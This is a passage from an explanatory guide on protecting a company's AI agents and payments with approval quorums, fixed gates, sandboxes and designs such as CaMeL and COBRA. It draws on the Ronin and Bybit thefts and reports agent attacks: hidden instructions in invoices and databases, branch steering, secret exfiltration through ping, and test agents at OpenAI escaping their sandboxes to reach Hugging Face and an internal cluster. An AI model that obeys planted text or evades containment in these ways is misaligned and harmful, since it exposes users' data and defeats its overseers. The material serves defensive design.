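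Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that copying them out at this rate would take a long time, so the security team might notice before the copy finished. The limit still works if both people approve a request they should have refused, much as the company's spending limits still apply when its approvers are fooled.

### Ronin: nine keys and too few organisations

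The Ronin bridge moved cryptocurrency between Ethereum and the blockchain that ran the game Axie Infinity. Any five of its nine validators could sign a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, a thief with five of the nine keys took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked currency USDC, then worth about $620 million in total. The FBI attributed the theft to hackers working for North Korea.

Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of the nine validators. It reported that the attacker got into its systems by deceiving an employee, and so gained control of those four. The fifth validator the attacker used belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users. In November 2021, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a surge in traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it to get the last signature.

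A five-of-nine rule withstands four compromised keys, so four is the most that any one organisation can safely hold. Sky Mavis held four, and a forgotten permission to sign for someone else let it produce a fifth signature, which made one break-in there enough to defeat the rule. A designer should therefore count the signatures that each organisation could produce, including those it can make for others. Permissions to sign for someone else should expire automatically.

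The company's approvers are equally close to their limit. Its IT lead runs two of the five. If the IT lead also got temporary access to a third during a colleague's holiday, a thief with the IT lead's password could outvote the other two.

Nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days, until a user tried and failed to withdraw 5,000 ether. Comparing the bridge's balance with its records every hour would have exposed the loss much sooner. Afterwards, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine and began adding validators from other organisations. Adding outside validators addressed the cause more directly, though the higher threshold would also have stopped this attack.

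### Bybit: three signatures on a false picture

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in ether on 21 February 2025. It kept the ether in a multisig wallet that required three signatures. Three authorised people signed the transaction that let the thieves take it, so the thieves didn't need to steal any of the signers' keys. The FBI again blamed North Korea.

The signers prepared transactions on a website run by Safe, the company that made the wallet software. The security firms Sygnia and Verichains found that attackers had altered the website's code in Safe's cloud storage. Safe traced the break-in to a developer's compromised computer. The altered code acted only on transactions from particular wallets, including Bybit's, and the attackers removed it about two minutes after the theft.

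Bybit's signers saw a website display a routine transfer between two of the exchange's wallets. The website sent different data to their hardware signing devices, including an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet. The devices couldn't show that data in readable form, so the signers approved it without being able to check it. The attackers' program then let them take the ether without anyone's approval.

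Every signer relied on the same website, so a single fault was enough to get the theft authorised, which in He and Yu's terms is a structural epistemic cut of one.

The wallet also let the same three signatures make a transfer or change the rules for all later transfers. A two-day delay on changes to the controlling program, with a plain-language alert to someone other than the signers, would have given Bybit a chance to cancel the change. The company's inventory already requires more approval for rule changes than for payments, but it should also add a delay for rule changes.

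### Setting up the company's two managers

Each manager should approve requests on a separate device that the payer and the orchestrator can't alter. The device gets the request directly from the gate and signs only what it can display in full. When a request would change a rule, the device should show the old rule beside the new one. Different people should install and update the two devices, as with the approvers' machines.

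The display should also highlight anything unusual about the request. If the finance manager sees "Harlow Metals changed its bank account three days ago", she has a reason to phone, but a green tick showing that the agents have approved would discourage her from doing so.

The gate can send each manager at most ten requests a day so that they have time to read each one. It should hold any others until the next day and warn the managers that something unusual is happening. If ordinary business regularly produces more than ten requests a day per manager, the company should raise the $20,000 limit or hire another approver instead of asking the managers to read faster.

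*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. For example, an operations manager shouldn't approve his own order for machinery, especially if his bonus depends on the machinery arriving on time.

The two managers still work for the same company, so someone who gains control of its management could obtain both signatures. Those signatures are enough for most purposes, but for changes to the quorum rule, the company could also require one from its outside accountant, much as ICANN relies on officers from other organisations.

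The company can measure how well its managers review requests by using the method from Anthropic's study. Each week, the gate sends one manager a forged request, which the gate will never carry out, and records the answer. A manager who reads no more carefully than the testers will probably approve the first one. To show that they miss fewer than 5% of forgeries, a manager would have to catch about 60 in a row, which would take more than a year of weekly tests.

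## What the design costs and when a simpler one is better

When five agents vote on an $8,400 payment, the model calls cost the company about two cents. The company spends more on keeping the five approvers separate and on having a person sort out each wrongly refused request. A designer can avoid much of this expense by requiring votes on fewer actions, and some systems don't need votes.

### A daily budget

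Suppose the company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, from reading invoices to installing code. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, measured what it costs to have a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge a single action: $0.00048 and 3.3 seconds. An approver has to read an invoice or other records, so this budget assumes that each vote costs ten times as much and takes 10 seconds. The other assumptions are:

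- All five approvers vote at the same time, and three must agree.
- The vote blocks 0.86% of good requests, as it does when each approver wrongly refuses 10%.
- Someone paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each blocked request.
- One request a day needs a manager, who also spends ten minutes on it at $60 an hour.

| Cost per day | Vote on all 1,000 actions | Vote on the riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
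| Votes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Model calls | $24 | $0.48 |
| Waiting, added up over all actions | 2.8 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| Good requests blocked | 8.6 | 0.17 |
| Staff time on blocked requests | $86 | $1.70 |
| Manager's time | $10 | $10 |
| Total | $120 | $12 |

The model's price matters less if only the riskiest actions need calls. With a model ten times as expensive, the calls would cost $240 a day for all actions but $4.80 for the 20 riskiest.

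Voting on the other 980 actions costs an extra $107 a day, or about $3,200 over 30 days. The main risk from those actions is theft through small payments, which the cumulative limits already cap at $15,000 in 30 days. Even if the votes stopped every such theft, they would save more than they cost only if the chance of losing the full $15,000 in any given month were above 21%.

The vote is clearly worthwhile for the $8,400 payment. It costs about 11 cents, including the time spent on blocked requests, and is worth that price if more than one such request in 76,000 is a forgery that the gate's fixed checks would miss.

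### Costs outside the budget

Keeping the approvers on separate networks under three administrators costs the same no matter how few votes the approvers cast. If this work takes four hours a week, it adds about $34 a day, nearly three times the total for the smaller budget. A company that makes two risky payments a month would do better to have both managers check them.

Approvers also break down. If each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least three of the five are unavailable at the same time for about five minutes a year. A gate that is down 0.1% of the time stops payments for almost nine hours a year. Adding a standby gate that starts only after the first has stopped therefore prevents more downtime than adding a sixth approver.

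Lost shares are more serious because the losses add up. Suppose each of five holders has a 2% chance per year of losing its share, and any three shares can rebuild the key. If nobody checks for five years, the company has a 0.76% chance of losing the key. Checking every year and restoring missing shares cuts that to about 0.04% over the same five years.

Extra agents can make a system easier to misuse. Hagag and colleagues found that most of the multi-agent designs they tested were more vulnerable than a single agent. On requests to write malware, splitting the work between two GPT-4o specialists raised the share of harmful tasks completed from 9.4% to 25.6%. It also cut success on ordinary coding tasks from 58% to 42%. Approvers don't carry out tasks, so these results apply to them only loosely. But they do read company records, and a quorum doesn't stop any one of them from leaking what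 it reads.

Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. After a bad payment, the log may show three agents' votes, a manager's signature and a rule that somebody wrote a year earlier. The company should make one named person accountable for each rule in its inventory.

### Cheaper ways to approve

A manager can approve spending in advance, such as up to $12,000 to Harlow Metals this quarter. One signature then replaces perhaps a dozen. But the company no longer reviews each payment, so a thief who controls both the payer and Harlow's account can take whatever remains of the allowance. The approval should name the account and expire at the end of the quarter.

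A manager can also sign 40 payments at once. The signature should cover a hash of the whole list, so that nobody can add another payment later. The gate should base the level of approval on the total, since 40 payments of $2,000 come to $80,000. Batching makes a person more likely to miss a forged invoice. It is worse for language models, because hidden text in one invoice could affect a model's judgement of the other 39. The approver agents should therefore judge each invoice in a separate call, even if a manager signs for the batch.

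With delayed execution, an action goes ahead after a fixed time, perhaps 24 working hours, unless somebody cancels it. Any approver or manager should be able to cancel. This takes almost no extra work, but silence counts as consent, so an attacker only has to go unnoticed. A delay works best when the person who would suffer from the action gets a clear alert. It doesn't suit urgent payments.

The largest saving comes from applying fixed rules before consulting any model. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer checks the operations that a coding agent's tools request from the operating system, such as opening a file. An average task required 28,167 decisions, and prepared rules and stored answers settled all but 7.8 of them. Sending nearly every decision to the model would have taken 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task, instead of 25 seconds and less than half a cent.

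However, stored answers can be too broad. In one run, the model allowed a harmless read from a system folder and extended the permission to everything in that folder. A malicious tool later read another file there without any check. Stored answers accounted for two of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer.

A small filter can also replace a language model that checks for attacks. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that one such filter, PIGuard, added 0.7 seconds per task and used no language-model tokens, while a language-model auditor added 24 seconds and about 4,000 tokens. But PIGuard let many adapted attacks through in the AutoDojo tests.

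### The case for one small gate

The company could put its effort into the gate instead of the approvers. The gate would pay an invoice only if the amount matched a purchase order and a delivery record, and the account matched the supplier's record. A weakness that all five approvers share can get a forged invoice paid, but no wording in the invoice could change the result of these comparisons.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security rules outside it. In all eleven real attacks on agents that it analyses, information flowed somewhere it shouldn't have, and in about half, the agent had more access than its task required. Claude Code, for example, asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown domains, but it ran *ping* without asking. An instruction hidden in a code file could therefore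 make the agent leak a secret by including it in the address that *ping* looked up. Narrower permissions would have prevented this without multi-party approval.

Rules are also easier to tighten than committees. If the company removes an action from the gate's permitted list, everything the gate already blocked stays blocked, but adding an approver to a committee without raising the threshold can make an attack easier. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) notes that a model used as a monitor still reads text that the agent controls, so an attacker who controls the agent can try to mislead the monitor too.

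Sandboxing and reversible actions require even less judgement. An agent with no network connection can't send customer records to a stranger, and a server that keeps its previous version can recover from a bad installation.

These controls have costs. Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that could reach only the folders the user selected. This isolation prevented customers' security software from monitoring the agent. At first, if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the part that interacts with the user out of the virtual machine.

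### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, applies this approach to a single agent. It uses two language models, and ordinary code controls what passes between them (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). Suppose an employee asks it to pay each of today's invoices that matches its purchase order.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, compares each one with its purchase order, and pays those that match.
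2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. When it needs the amount from an invoice, it asks a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values calculated from other values inherit their labels.
4. Before each tool call, fixed policies check the labels. One policy might refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice instead of the supplier's record.

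Hidden text in an invoice might make the quarantined model report the wrong amount, but comparing that amount with the purchase order should catch the error. The text can't add a payment to the program, because the planning model never reads it.

Defences against planted instructions don't always need much more computation. *ATrust* (2026) reports a defence that used 9–16% more tokens than an undefended agent, and the one in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) used about 45% more.

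CaMeL normally checks its policies as the program runs, so a missing approval may come to light only after hours of work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before it starts. One of its example rules requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program lacks that step, the checker returns the path and the planning model tries again. The check handles loops conservatively, so it can reject some safe programs. It also can't verify that the approver will judge well.

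### Where CaMeL falls short

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. They asked the team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents followed their programs. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the text as part of its user's instructions and added the email to the outsider.

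The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and doesn't let tool output enter the instructions. In tests with five models on office, banking and travel tasks, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were not adaptive, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the results are weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

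The protected teams also completed fewer ordinary tasks:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, excluding tasks it refused | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |

Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If an invoice was in an unexpected format, for example, the program might have no step for dealing with it.

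Programs that operate a computer through its screen need many alternative steps, since the planning model can't know what will appear. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such tasks and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. They also identified an attack called branch steering, in which false information leads the agent to take harmful steps that are already in its program. Suppose the company's program uses a new account number if the supplier's website announces one. A thief who can post on the website could then make the program use the thief's account number by announcing it there, without adding any instructions.

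In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found that branch steering succeeded in 94.4% of tests against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a fixed program. Their system, COBRA, also fixes in advance which destinations and values each path may use. It stopped every attack in the same tests and succeeded on harmless tasks 97% as often as the fixed-program agent.

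COBRA was less useful on a broader set of 361 desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of them alone and 38.8% within COBRA. The model calls cost $0.33 to $0.63 per task, depending on the models used. That includes doing the task as well as protecting it, so it isn't comparable with the two cents for a vote.

### What security costs a team of agents

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on teams of agents that fixed software bugs in a shared code repository. Without a defence, a single compromised agent succeeded in 72% of runs. Having a quarantined model summarise tool output cut this to 48%, but the share of bugs the team resolved fell by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries lost information. Having a second model check each action cut the attack's success rate to 12%.

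The checking model wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of ordinary tasks. The agents usually recovered by trying again, and their success on those tasks didn't measurably change. A company would therefore need to count both blocked actions and finished tasks to see how much the checker disrupts ordinary work. Making the checker less strict removed the false alarms but raised the attack's success rate to 30%.

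Two agents working together succeeded in 30% of runs whether or not a checker reviewed their actions one at a time, because each agent's actions could look harmless on their own. None of the four defences tested made a measurable difference. The company's approvers also judge one request at a time, so they may have the same weakness as the checker. Cumulative limits can catch some of these attacks because they add up actions by different agents.

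### What a gate cannot judge

Some actions are dangerous only in context. Deleting an old backup is routine unless it is the last one that works. In He and Yu's test of Semantic Quorum Assurance, fixed rules let through about a third of unsafe changes, while the panel of models let through almost none. Better rules might have narrowed the gap, but someone would have had to anticipate each danger.

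A gate can refuse everything its rules don't cover, but it will then block some legitimate actions too. When Joos and Pradel removed the model from AgentBouncer and had it refuse every tool call its rules didn't cover, none of their 340 attacks succeeded, but 13.9% of legitimate calls failed. With the model, 0.25% of legitimate calls failed and 10.6% of attacks succeeded. Keeping the model may be better for a coding agent on a disposable machine, but for an agent that can use the company's bank account, it is safer to refuse and ask a person.

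Some policies are also hard to write as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of "do not share sensitive data", where the meaning of "sensitive" depends on the situation. A model can translate such a policy into fixed rules, but the gate will then consistently enforce any mistakes the model made. COBRA has a similar limit, since it can't distinguish a polite comment from an offensive one sent to the same address.

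The gate can fail too. Anthropic let Claude Cowork contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own. An attacker hid instructions and an access key in a file, and the agent used that key to upload the user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. The gate allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own token.

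A larger failure occurred during internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software to get around their network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes the failure to incomplete enforcement and argues that containment can still work if it covers indirect routes.

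The company needs a gate with or without approvers, and if the gate holds the bank token, a serious bug in it can defeat either design. If a service accepts threshold signatures, the company can instead give shares of the signing key to several small checking programs on separate machines. This removes the single point of failure without relying on a language model's judgment, although the programs could still share a mistaken rule.

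### Choosing the cheapest adequate design

The table is based on the company having enough risky actions to justify running five approvers. If it has only a few a month, its second manager can check them, and the agents don't need to vote.

| Kind of action | Cheapest adequate design | Main risk of anything cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices, drafting payments and testing code | A sandbox and narrow permissions | An agent sends private data outside |
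| Restarting servers | A fixed limit on how many are offline | An outage |
| Small payments to known suppliers | Fixed checks and cumulative limits | A thief makes many small payments |
| Payments of $1,000 to $20,000 to known suppliers | Fixed checks, then three of five approvers, with a cumulative limit | A suspicious invoice passes every fixed check |
| Larger payments and changes to bank details | The same, plus a manager who phones the supplier | One trick fools all the models |
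| Installing code on production servers | A trial in a sandbox, three of five approvers, a manager's signature and a quick way to undo the change | Hostile code reaches customer data |
| Deleting a database | Three of five approvers, a manager, a delay and a separate backup | Permanent loss |
| Exporting customer records | No access by default, and three of five approvers and a manager for each export | A leak that nobody can undo |
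| Using a backup key a few times a year | Shares held by people or simple programs, with yearly checks | Theft or loss of the only copy |
| Freezing the bank credential | Either manager alone | Theft continues during the vote |
| Changing approvers, limits or rules | Three of five approvers, both managers and a delay | An attacker gains control of everything above |
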